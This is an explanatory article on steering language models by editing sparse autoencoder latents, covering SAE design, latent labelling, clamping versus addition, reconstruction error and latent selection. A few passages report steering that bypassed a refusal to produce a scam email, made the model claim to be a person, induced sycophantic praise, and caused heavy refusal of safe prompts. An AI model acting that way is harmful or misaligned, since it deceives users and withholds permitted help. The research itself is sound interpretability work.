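# Steering language models by editing sparse autoencoder latents, and how specific the effects are

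## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it means to steer with one

Steering a language model means changing what it writes by altering its internal state while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites this internal state as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is a latent (many papers say "feature"), and many latents correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in code or flattery. To steer with an SAE, a researcher picks a latent, sets it higher or lower than its natural value and converts the list back into an internal state, and the model continues from there. The technique became widely known in May 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude online that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its answers.

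### The residual stream

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a vector, called the residual stream or hidden state, through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

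This additive design makes steering easy. A layer's contribution stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so a vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer reaches later layers in the same way as the model's own contributions. The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space and the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. Trying to interpret a single coordinate is therefore unlikely to be useful, so interpretability researchers look at directions instead.

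### Concepts as directions, and why they overlap

The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In the notation of a recent survey, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, it reads

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state for input $x$, $w_j$ is a fixed direction for concept $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ measures how strongly that concept is present. If this hypothesis is roughly right, adding some multiple of $w_j$ to the hidden state should make the model continue as though concept $j$ were more present. Some cases fit the hypothesis badly. The survey cites experiments in which days, months and years lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, which a single direction and strength cannot capture, although several correlated one-dimensional concepts could also produce a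 circle.

A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a model that can discuss most of what people write about plausibly needs more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works as long as the concepts are sparse, meaning only a few are present at a time.

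A simple example has three concepts in a plane, with unit-length directions 120 degrees apart, so that any two have an inner product of −1/2. If only concept 1 is present, at strength $t$, the hidden state's inner products with the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting the negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly, even though the plane has only two dimensions. But if all three concepts are present equally, their directions cancel, and the hidden state is the same as if none were present.

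In this toy world, if concept 2 is present at strength $t$, steering by adding $2t$ along direction 1 raises the reading for concept 1 to $1.5t$, as intended. It also unintentionally lowers the reading for concept 2 from $t$ to zero.

The overlaps can be far smaller in thousands of dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that among $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$. This minimum is about 0.016 for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, compared with 0.5 for three directions in a plane. An overlap of 0.016 is small but not zero, and there are a great many pairs. It is less certain how closely real language models match this picture, and *Toy Models of Superposition* left open how far its own results apply to them.

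### The autoencoder

If a hidden state is a sparse sum of overlapping directions, one can try to work out the directions by looking at a very large number of hidden states. An SAE does this with two maps, an encoder and a decoder. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the general form, which in the present notation is

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

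The encoder, on the left, turns the hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of latent values $z$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these values to zero. The decoder multiplies each value $z_i$ by its own vector $d_i$ (column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$), then sums the results and adds a constant to get the rebuilt hidden state $\hat h$. The vector $d_i$ is called the decoder direction of latent $i$. It is what one unit of that latent contributes to $\hat h$, so steering with the latent pushes the hidden state in that direction. The reconstruction error, $h - \hat h$, is the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to rebuild.

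To train the SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect its hidden states, and adjust the two maps to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, $S(z)$ penalises too much activity in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. Training doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should learn, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

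Versions of the SAE differ mainly in how they keep the list sparse:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and penalises the sum of the remaining values, which has the unwanted side effect of shrinking the values that survive.
- A JumpReLU SAE, the design that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, leaves anything above it untouched, and penalises the number of active latents.
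- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained at large scale, keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

A latent's value has no natural unit, because halving $z_i$ and doubling the length of $d_i$ gives the same reconstruction. Designers deal with this by fixing the length of the decoder directions or by building that length into the penalty. Either way, a steering value of 8 is hard to interpret without knowing the convention and the latent's usual range.

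Even a very large SAE can fail to capture much of what is in a model's hidden state. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Steering methods therefore need a way to handle the reconstruction error, because discarding it makes the model's predictions much worse.

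A more basic doubt is whether latents are the model's own units or just a convenient way of dividing up its hidden states. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the units the model uses.

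### How a latent gets its label

Training produces latents that have numbers but no names. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and the SAE, then read the passages where the latent is most active. With millions of latents, nobody can do this by hand, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes a short description, called a label. Researchers commonly check a label by having a language model predict, from the label alone, how active the latent will be on passages that weren't used to write the label.

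Labelling a single latent accurately can take many tests. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), the Anthropic study behind the bridge demonstration, describes a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model, that was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. The latent also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to the same misspelling in ordinary English, which ruled out a general typo latent. It did respond to division by zero and to invalid input in function calls. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but suspected that other latents cover other kinds of error.

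For four latents with simple labels, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the label for about a thousand activations per latent. Text that activated a latent strongly fitted its label well, and text that activated it weakly fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop", but for which the label "stop" scored well.

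Even a perfect label of this kind describes only what switches a latent on, not what happens when someone turns it up. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent could in principle respond reliably to something and have no function in the model, so they used steering to check.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrations

Before this work, researchers were already changing models' behaviour by adding steering vectors to their hidden states. They typically built these vectors by contrasting the model's hidden states on two sets of examples. Earlier in 2024, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had also tried steering with SAE latents. Templeton and colleagues worked at a larger scale and gave memorable examples. Their paper appeared on Anthropic's website on 21 May 2024 but on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, so a citation with the later date refers to the same experiments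 on a model from early 2024.

The team trained three ReLU SAEs on the residual stream halfway up the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. That left about 12 million in use.

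To steer, the researchers clamped a latent, meaning they set it to a fixed value regardless of its natural value. They did this at every token position, kept the reconstruction error in place, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They gave steering strength as a multiple of the latent's highest value on the SAE's training data.

| Label of the latent | Clamped to | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|
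| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | A description of itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 × maximum | An invented error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 × maximum | The result that faulty code would have given without its bug |
| Addition | 5 × maximum | 3, as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 × maximum | Extravagant praise for a user who claimed to have coined an old proverb |
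| Scam emails | 10 × maximum | A scam email, where the unsteered model refused |
| AI assistant | −2 × maximum | A claim to be a person, when asked who it was |

Later that week, Anthropic opened the bridge version to the public for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. An outside user asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

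Templeton and colleagues concluded that steering changes outputs in specific and interpretable ways, and took this as compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the latents. The argument has some force because they wrote the labels from texts where a latent was active, then turned it up in texts where it was inactive, and the behaviour still matched. They also saw a practical advantage over ordinary steering vectors, since an SAE is trained once and yields millions of candidate directions, including ones nobody would have thought to look for.

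The evidence is weaker than the examples make it seem. In one comparison, the researchers tested latents against steering vectors built from one or two examples each, using seven cases they had picked because latent steering already worked there. The vectors did about as well as the latents in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. The researchers acknowledged that vectors built from more data might match or beat latents, and that they had made no rigorous comparison.

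Coverage was also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Getting interesting results typically required setting a latent to values outside the range it reaches on its own, and extreme values (around 100 times its maximum) typically reduced the output to nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The team said plainly that it had not shown any latent to be useful for safety, only that many looked as if they might be.

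Some of the transcripts contain more than the latent's label suggests. When a latent for hatred and slurs was set to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. When a latent labelled as awareness of gender bias was set to 5 times its maximum, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with female pronouns and then added remarks on gender stereotypes. That output could reflect awareness of gender bias, the bias itself, or both.

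The bridge edit fixed one latent out of 34 million, which Anthropic fairly called "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, but it made the bridge turn up in most answers, relevant or not. Latent steering is attractive because editing one labelled latent might produce one readable change. Testing this requires measuring the on-target effect, which is the change the experimenter wanted, and the off-target effects, which are all the others, whether on related concepts, unrelated abilities or fluency. The specificity of an edit is the size of its on-target effect compared with its off-target effects. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" differently, for whether a concept is really present in the text when its latent is active. They did not measure the specificity of steering, and a collection of chosen transcripts cannot replace that measurement.

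## Turning an edited code back into a hidden state

Researchers turn an edited code, or list of latents, back into a hidden state in three main ways. They often compare results without mentioning that the methods differed, even though some of the differences matter a good deal.

### Three forms of the edit

Suppose the aim is to clamp latent $f$ to the value $\alpha$. The most literal method is to decode the edited code and pass on the result. Changing one value from $z_f$ to $\alpha$ changes one term of the decoder's sum:

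$$h' = \hat h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

The next layer receives an edited reconstruction without the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$. The error is missing at every token, even where $\alpha$ equals $z_f$ and the edit should change nothing.

A researcher can avoid this by computing the error before the edit and adding it back afterwards. Since $\hat h + e = h$, this gives

$$h' = \hat h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f + e = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

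The other latents and the decoder's constant cancel, so the result is the original hidden state plus a multiple of one direction, no matter how badly the SAE reconstructs $h$.

Addition does without decoding altogether and uses a fixed multiple $c$:

$$h' = h + c\, d_f$$

*No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, steers in this way.

Clamping with the error restored is therefore the same as addition with $c = \alpha - z_f$, recomputed at each token. Both edits move the hidden state along the same line and differ only in the size and sign of the change.

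The equivalence also means that an edit needs only part of the SAE. Addition uses one decoder direction and no encoder. Clamping with the error restored also needs $z_f$, which can be computed from a single row of the encoder in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE. In a TopK SAE, a latent's value depends on whether other latents outrank it, so computing $z_f$ requires the whole encoder, as Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *AXBENCH*.

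### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has two latents, no biases, and decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. For the hidden state $h = (2.7, 1.0)$, the encoder gives the code $(2, 1)$. The decoder rebuilds $2d_1 + 1d_2 = (2.6, 0.8)$, so the error is $(0.1, 0.2)$.

Clamping the first latent to 6 moves the state by $6 - 2 = 4$ units along $d_1$. With the error restored, the new state is $(6.7, 1.0)$, which equals the original state plus $4d_1$. Without the error, the new state is $(6.6, 0.8)$.

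Suppose a later layer has a linear reader for the second concept, which takes the inner product of the hidden state with $d_2$. Before the edit, the reading is $0.6 \times 2.7 + 0.8 \times 1.0 = 2.42$. After clamping with the error restored, it is 4.82. The increase of 2.4 is the size of the push times the overlap between the two directions, $4 \times 0.6$. It occurs even though the second latent is still 1 in the edited code, and restoring the error does not prevent it.

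Clamping and addition come apart when the latent's natural value varies from token to token. If the first latent's natural value is 8 at some other token, clamping it to 6 moves the state by −2 along $d_1$. An edit meant to amplify the concept has suppressed it, at exactly the token where the concept was strongest. Wu and colleagues tried a variant that rules this out, minimum clamping, which raises a latent to the target if it is lower and otherwise leaves it alone. The pushes along $d_1$ compare as follows:

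| Natural value | Clamp to 6 | Minimum clamp to 6 | Add 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| 2 | +4 | +4 | +6 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | +6 |

The reversal can happen when the clamp is mild. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes clamping a set of latents to one or two times their mean value on true-positive cases. At a multiplier of one, the clamp lowers a latent wherever it was above that mean. The reversal can't happen at the settings of the Golden Gate demonstration, where the target was ten times the latent's maximum.

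Clamping a latent at every token also gives it the same value everywhere, so later layers lose the information its variation carried about where the concept appears in the text. Adding a constant to the latent shifts all its values equally and preserves their differences.

### What dropping the error costs

Decoding the latents without adding back the reconstruction error replaces the model's hidden state with an approximation, even if no latent is edited. A fair test of this form of steering would therefore compare the steered model with one that runs on the unedited reconstruction. The gap between that baseline and the original model is the performance lost to reconstruction alone. In Gao and colleagues' test on GPT-4, this loss was equivalent to losing about nine tenths of the pretraining compute.

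Benchmark scores can fail to show this kind of degradation. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini on the reconstruction from its sixth layer, without editing any latents. Accuracy fell from 68.80% to 66.46% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It rose from 65.00% to 66.25% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and from 82.50% to 85.67% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers reasonably described performance as largely unaffected.

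Substituting reconstructions does much more damage in some other set-ups. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs on a model that handles both images and text. Substituting reconstructions at only the image tokens slightly reduced accuracy on questions about pictures. Substituting them at all tokens reduced accuracy almost to chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers. The researchers suspected that this happened because they had trained the SAEs mainly on image captions with simple instructions, then tested them on harder multiple-choice questions. If so, a reconstruction that is harmless on one kind of text may do serious damage on another, so someone steering a chat model with an SAE trained on web pages has reason to check.

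Replacing the hidden state at several layers does more damage. *ReSAE* (2026) reports a loss of 2.398 at best for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model after replacement at four layers, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. Each SAE in that test received the original model's hidden state, which is easier than running the replacements in sequence, where later SAEs receive states that earlier ones have already altered.

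The share of variance an SAE explains, its usual quality score, is a poor guide to how well its reconstruction can replace the hidden state. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lies along a single direction. This is caused by massive activations, a few extremely large values that appear at particular tokens. An SAE can therefore score very well by reconstructing that one direction accurately. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If the reconstruction error is dropped, the later layers don't receive that third. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on hidden states with the dominant direction removed, then added it back afterwards. Substituting these reconstructions did up to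 44% less damage to the model's predictions.

Restoring the error takes one subtraction and one addition per token, so there is rarely a good reason to leave it out when steering. An easy way to test whether an implementation restores it is to set $\alpha$ to the latent's natural value, which should give back exactly the original hidden state and therefore the original output.

### Which form the main studies use

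Templeton and colleagues clamp latents and restore the error, as do Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) in *Steering LLMs?*. O'Brien and colleagues do the same in their main experiments, although their appendix describes restoring the error as optional. Wu and colleagues use addition for the main results of AxBench, a benchmark that scores many steering methods on the same tasks.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, add a multiple of the largest value in the code to the latent's natural value, then pass on the decoded result without the error term. In the notation used here, this is $h' = h - e + c\, d_f$, or addition with the reconstruction error removed. They introduce the method as similar to that of Templeton and colleagues, who set the latent's value instead of adding to it and who keep the error.

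| Study | Model | Layers | Change to the latent | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle | Set to a value | Restored |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Phi-3 Mini | 6 | Set to a value | Restored |
| Wu and colleagues, main results | Gemma-2 2B; 9B | 10, 20; 20, 31 | Raised by an amount | Untouched |
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B; 9B | Many | Raised by an amount | Dropped |
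| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma-2 9B | 17, 32 | Set to a value | Restored |

The studies on Gemma-2 (open models from Google) all report AxBench scores. Arad and colleagues compare their scores with those of Wu and colleagues to show the benefit of choosing latents better. But on the 9B model, Arad and colleagues already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31 before any such choice, while Wu and colleagues scored 0.191 and 0.140. Something other than the choice of latents must explain that part of the gap, possibly the form of the edit or the way each team set the steering strength.

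### AxBench's test of clamping against addition

Wu and colleagues compared forms of the edit directly in an appendix. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAEs for Gemma-2 and steered the model towards each concept while it answered ten general instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. For each concept, they chose the steering strength that scored best on half the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

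| Form of the edit | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean | Win rate against addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | – |
| Addition, maximum remeasured | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.163 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 48.3% |
| Minimum clamping | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 40.5% |
| Clamping, error restored | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 | 41.6% |

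In all four edits, strength is a multiple of the latent's maximum value. The row marked "remeasured" uses the maximum from the benchmark's own data instead of a public database, which made little difference. The win rate is the share of concepts on which an edit beat addition, with a tie counting as half a win. All the scores are low on a scale that runs to 2 (prompting averaged 0.894), but clamping averaged only about half as much as addition.

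The size of this gap is puzzling. At any token where the latent is inactive, clamping to a value and adding that value are the same edit. The instructions weren't particularly related to the concepts, so most latents were probably inactive on most of the prompt. The two edits should differ mainly once the answer takes up the concept and the latent becomes active by itself. Clamping then pushes less than addition does, but a higher clamp value could make up for that, and the team tried values up to 100 times the maximum. Minimum clamping, which can't suppress strongly active latents, scored about the same, so suppression doesn't explain the gap either.

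One possible explanation is a mismatch between the SAEs and the model. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version with SAEs trained on the base version, since no others were available. Addition uses only the decoder direction, but clamping also uses the encoder to compute $z_f$ at every token, which may be less accurate on a model the SAE was not trained on. This would fit the results: clamping scored less than half as much as addition at both layers of the 2B model, but 66% and 86% as much at the two layers of the 9B model. The researchers describe clamping as improving with scale, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

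They also found that very small clamp values affected the model much as very large ones did, putting more of the concept into the answers and making them follow the instructions less well. This is odd because, by the formula for clamping, a small target should barely move an inactive latent. However, the formula printed in the paper leaves out the encoder's threshold and bias. If the code did the same, $z_f$ would be a large negative number for many inactive latents, and clamping to nearly zero would still produce a sizeable push. This explanation is a guess, and the printed formula may be shorthand.

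The ablation therefore shows that clamping did worse in this implementation, with these SAEs and latents, but it is weak evidence that clamping is worse in general. Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled latents differently, clamped them in the 9B model, and came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method.

### Layer and token positions

An SAE is trained on one layer of one model. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists the need to train a new SAE for each layer as a practical burden. Researchers therefore tend to choose a layer before they know how well steering works there. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of 42 because they expected steering to work reasonably well in the second half of the model, then picked layer 17 arbitrarily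 to test whether the method also worked there.

O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs at every sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini and used layer 6 because its training loss was far lower than that of the other layers. Given Delisle and Tan's findings on massive activations, a low loss may reflect one dominant direction more than how well an SAE captures the rest of the state. It also doesn't directly measure how well the SAE works for steering.

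The AxBench scores don't show which layer is best. Using addition, Wu and colleagues scored higher at the earlier of the two layers in both models. On the 9B model, Arad and colleagues scored higher at the later layer before filtering their latents, but higher at the earlier layer with their strictest filter (0.546 versus 0.470).

The choice of which tokens to edit gets less attention. Jørgensen and Hansen edit every token, as Templeton and colleagues did, and explicitly include the start token, a special marker before the text. A change at a prompt token reaches the answer only through attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, so in effect it changes how the model interprets the question. A change at the most recent token also acts directly on the prediction of the next word. Someone who wants the model to understand a question normally but answer it differently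 might therefore edit only the generated tokens. When every token is edited, the results don't show how much of the effect comes from the prompt and how much from the answer.

Massive activations often occur at the start token, which is a reason to treat it separately. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position in Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction's share of the variance dropped from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. In their Llama SAE, 62 latents helped rebuild this direction and were active almost only at the start token.

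Nothing comes before the start token, so its hidden state is the same for every prompt, and an edit there makes the same change every time. Later tokens also tend to attend heavily to it. Because this hidden state has a large norm, adding a fixed vector may change it relatively little, but replacing it with a poor reconstruction may change it substantially. Reproducing a steering result therefore requires knowing whether the edit included this token.

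### Suppressing a latent

Clamping a latent to zero adds $-z_f\, d_f$ to the hidden state, so it has no effect at tokens where the latent is inactive. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the decoder direction $d_f$ changes the hidden state at every token, whether or not the latent is active.

Even where the latent is active, clamping it to zero doesn't erase the concept. In the worked example, clamping the latent and restoring the error gives the state $(0.7, 1.0)$. A linear readout along $d_1$ is still 0.7, of which 0.6 comes from the second latent and 0.1 from the reconstruction error. One drawback of restoring the error is that it also restores any trace of the concept that the SAE failed to capture.

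A latent can also be clamped below zero, which Templeton and colleagues note produces a negative multiple of the decoder direction. Because the encoder never produces a negative value for any text, the passages used to label the latent offer little guidance about what this edit will do. For instance, the negative clamp on the AI-assistant latent made Claude claim to be a person, not just fail to mention being an assistant.

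Suppression can also do damage that has little to do with any concept. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs often rebuild the dominant direction from several latents, each of which points partly elsewhere, with the stray parts cancelling out. Setting one of these latents to zero leaves the stray parts of the others uncancelled. In GPT-2, removing a single latent could raise perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, by 17%. In four models, removing only the stray part of each of the 50 most influential latents reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent. These latents mostly did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. A large effect from zeroing a latent is therefore not good evidence that the latent represents something important.

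O'Brien and colleagues tried to amplify a refusal latent only where it was already present, by multiplying the encoder's raw value instead of replacing it. A factor of 100 slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts and did not change benchmark scores. Factors above 500 sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU, so the latent must have had a nonzero raw value even on ordinary exam questions.

### Editing several latents at once

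With the error restored, clamping a set $S$ of latents adds up their separate pushes:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} (\alpha_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

Templeton and colleagues suspected that a single latent has to be set to unnaturally high values because, in ordinary text, several related latents would be active together. Spreading the edit over the group might keep each latent closer to its usual range.

Edits along overlapping directions reinforce one another. Clamping both latents in the worked example to 6 adds $4d_1 + 5d_2$ to the hidden state. The hidden state's dot product with $d_1$ then rises by $4 + 5 \times 0.6 = 7$, rather than the 4 from clamping the first latent alone. Strengths that work for each latent alone may therefore be too high when both are clamped.

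O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal latents in Phi-3 Mini to 12. Clamping one raised refusals of unsafe prompts on the Wild Guard test from 58.33% to 79.10%, and clamping the other raised them to 96.02%. Clamping both raised them to 98.81%, but the model also refused 90.26% of safe prompts, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.50% to 8.34%. With only the stronger latent clamped, GSM8K accuracy was 35.56%.

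Much lower clamp values worked better on a different test, which used automatically generated strings designed to stop the model from refusing. Clamping both latents to 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 53.75% to 13.00%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.80% to 65.79% and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. The team did not report testing a single latent against the same attacks, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from using two latents or from the lower values.

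## Choosing which latent to edit

If five latents have "baseball" in their labels, the one most reliably active on passages about baseball may not make a model write about baseball, though it is the natural choice. The label describes only what activates the latent. Training fits the latent's decoder direction to help reconstruct the hidden state at the tokens where the latent is active, and adding that direction at other tokens need not produce text about baseball.

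A latent that detects a word often doesn't make the model produce that word when turned up, because the model has to predict the next token rather than repeat the current one. At the word "primary", the hidden state must record the current word so that later layers can predict "school" or "election". A latent that encodes this may detect "primary" almost perfectly, but turning it up elsewhere makes the model continue as though "primary" had just appeared.

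### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues measure these two roles separately. Both scores start from the tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes. To find these tokens, they pass the direction through the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix, which turns a final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This shortcut, called the logit lens, skips the layers between the latent and the final normalisation. They keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens, a list called $L$ here.

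The input score measures whether the latent is active on the same tokens that it promotes. The researchers take between 20 and 100 passages where the latent is strongly active and note the most active token in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in $L$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures what happens when someone turns the latent up. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the largest value in the code. They then look at the model's prediction for the next token and find the token from $L$ that ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the rank-weighted probability and the output score are

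$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

On a neutral prompt the unsteered term is close to zero, so one steered run of the model is enough.

The rank weighting makes little difference in practice. Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th gets a weight of 0.996. The output score is therefore roughly the probability of the single best token on the list. This favours latents whose concept fits in one word, and a latent for sarcasm or a formal tone could steer well but score poorly. A high score means that the latent strongly promotes its own tokens, but the score is calculated without the label, so someone still has to check that these are the right tokens.

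Two of the paper's examples show the difference. A latent at layer 8 promotes variants of "primary" and is active on the same word, with an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect on the topic, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A latent at layer 22 promotes variants of "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model repeated "hair".

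Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents at every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the layers between typically scored low on both, which may mean that they do intermediate work or that a method based on single tokens describes them poorly.

Few latents scored high on both measures, and those that did were often awkward to steer with. One at layer 18 mainly promotes "contact", but steering with it produced sentences full of "lenses". Another promotes "mission" but produced "statement". As with "primary" and "school", the model wrote the word that tends to follow the promoted one. More generally, the researchers found that latents with high input scores tended to produce words that commonly occur next to their top token, even when their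 output scores were also high.

The researchers tested whether the output score helps with selection by having the model continue 50 neutral openings by up to 20 tokens. They measured generation success, the average number of tokens from $L$ in each continuation. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised generation success from about 0.5–0.6 without filtering to 1.1–1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents and raised success by about 0.4, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference.

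Some of this gain comes from moving to later layers. Unfiltered latents there already had a generation success of about 0.8, though filtering raised it to the same 1.1 to 1.4. The comparison is also partly circular because the output score and generation success both depend on the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a more independent test, since its judge grades answers against the label, and filtering raised scores there too. However, the filtered average covers only the concepts whose latents passed. A user whose concept has only one latent, with a low score, learns that it will probably steer badly but gets no replacement.

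### Matching latents to human-written tags

Jørgensen and Hansen went back to selecting latents by their activity, but replaced the language-model labels with human-written tags. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, where users tag each post by topic.

For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a latent is active. If the share is above a threshold, the latent counts as predicting the tag. They try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep whichever works best for each pair of latent and tag. The measure of fit is a calibrated F1 score:

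$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the latent picks out, $FP$ is the number of untagged posts it picks out, and $FN$ is the number of tagged posts it misses. The tag's actual frequency is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a reference frequency, which the researchers set to 0.001. The formula gives the F1 score the latent would have if its tag occurred on one post in a thousand, so scores for rare and common tags can be compared.

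The calibration can change which latent scores highest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so $\pi = 0.01$ and $w \approx 10$. Latent A activates on 80 posts with the tag and 20 without it, and latent B activates on 50 with the tag and 2 without it.

| | Tagged posts found | False alarms | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Latent B | 50 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

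A has the higher ordinary score, but B has the higher calibrated score. Jørgensen and Hansen found that a low $\pi_0$ helped a lot. They suspect this is because users don't tag topics that a post mentions only in passing, so it helps to require a strong signal.

They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs. They tuned these settings on seven of the forums, so the other four were a fairer test. The selected latents steered well at both layer 32 and layer 17, but the same approach did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different family of SAEs.

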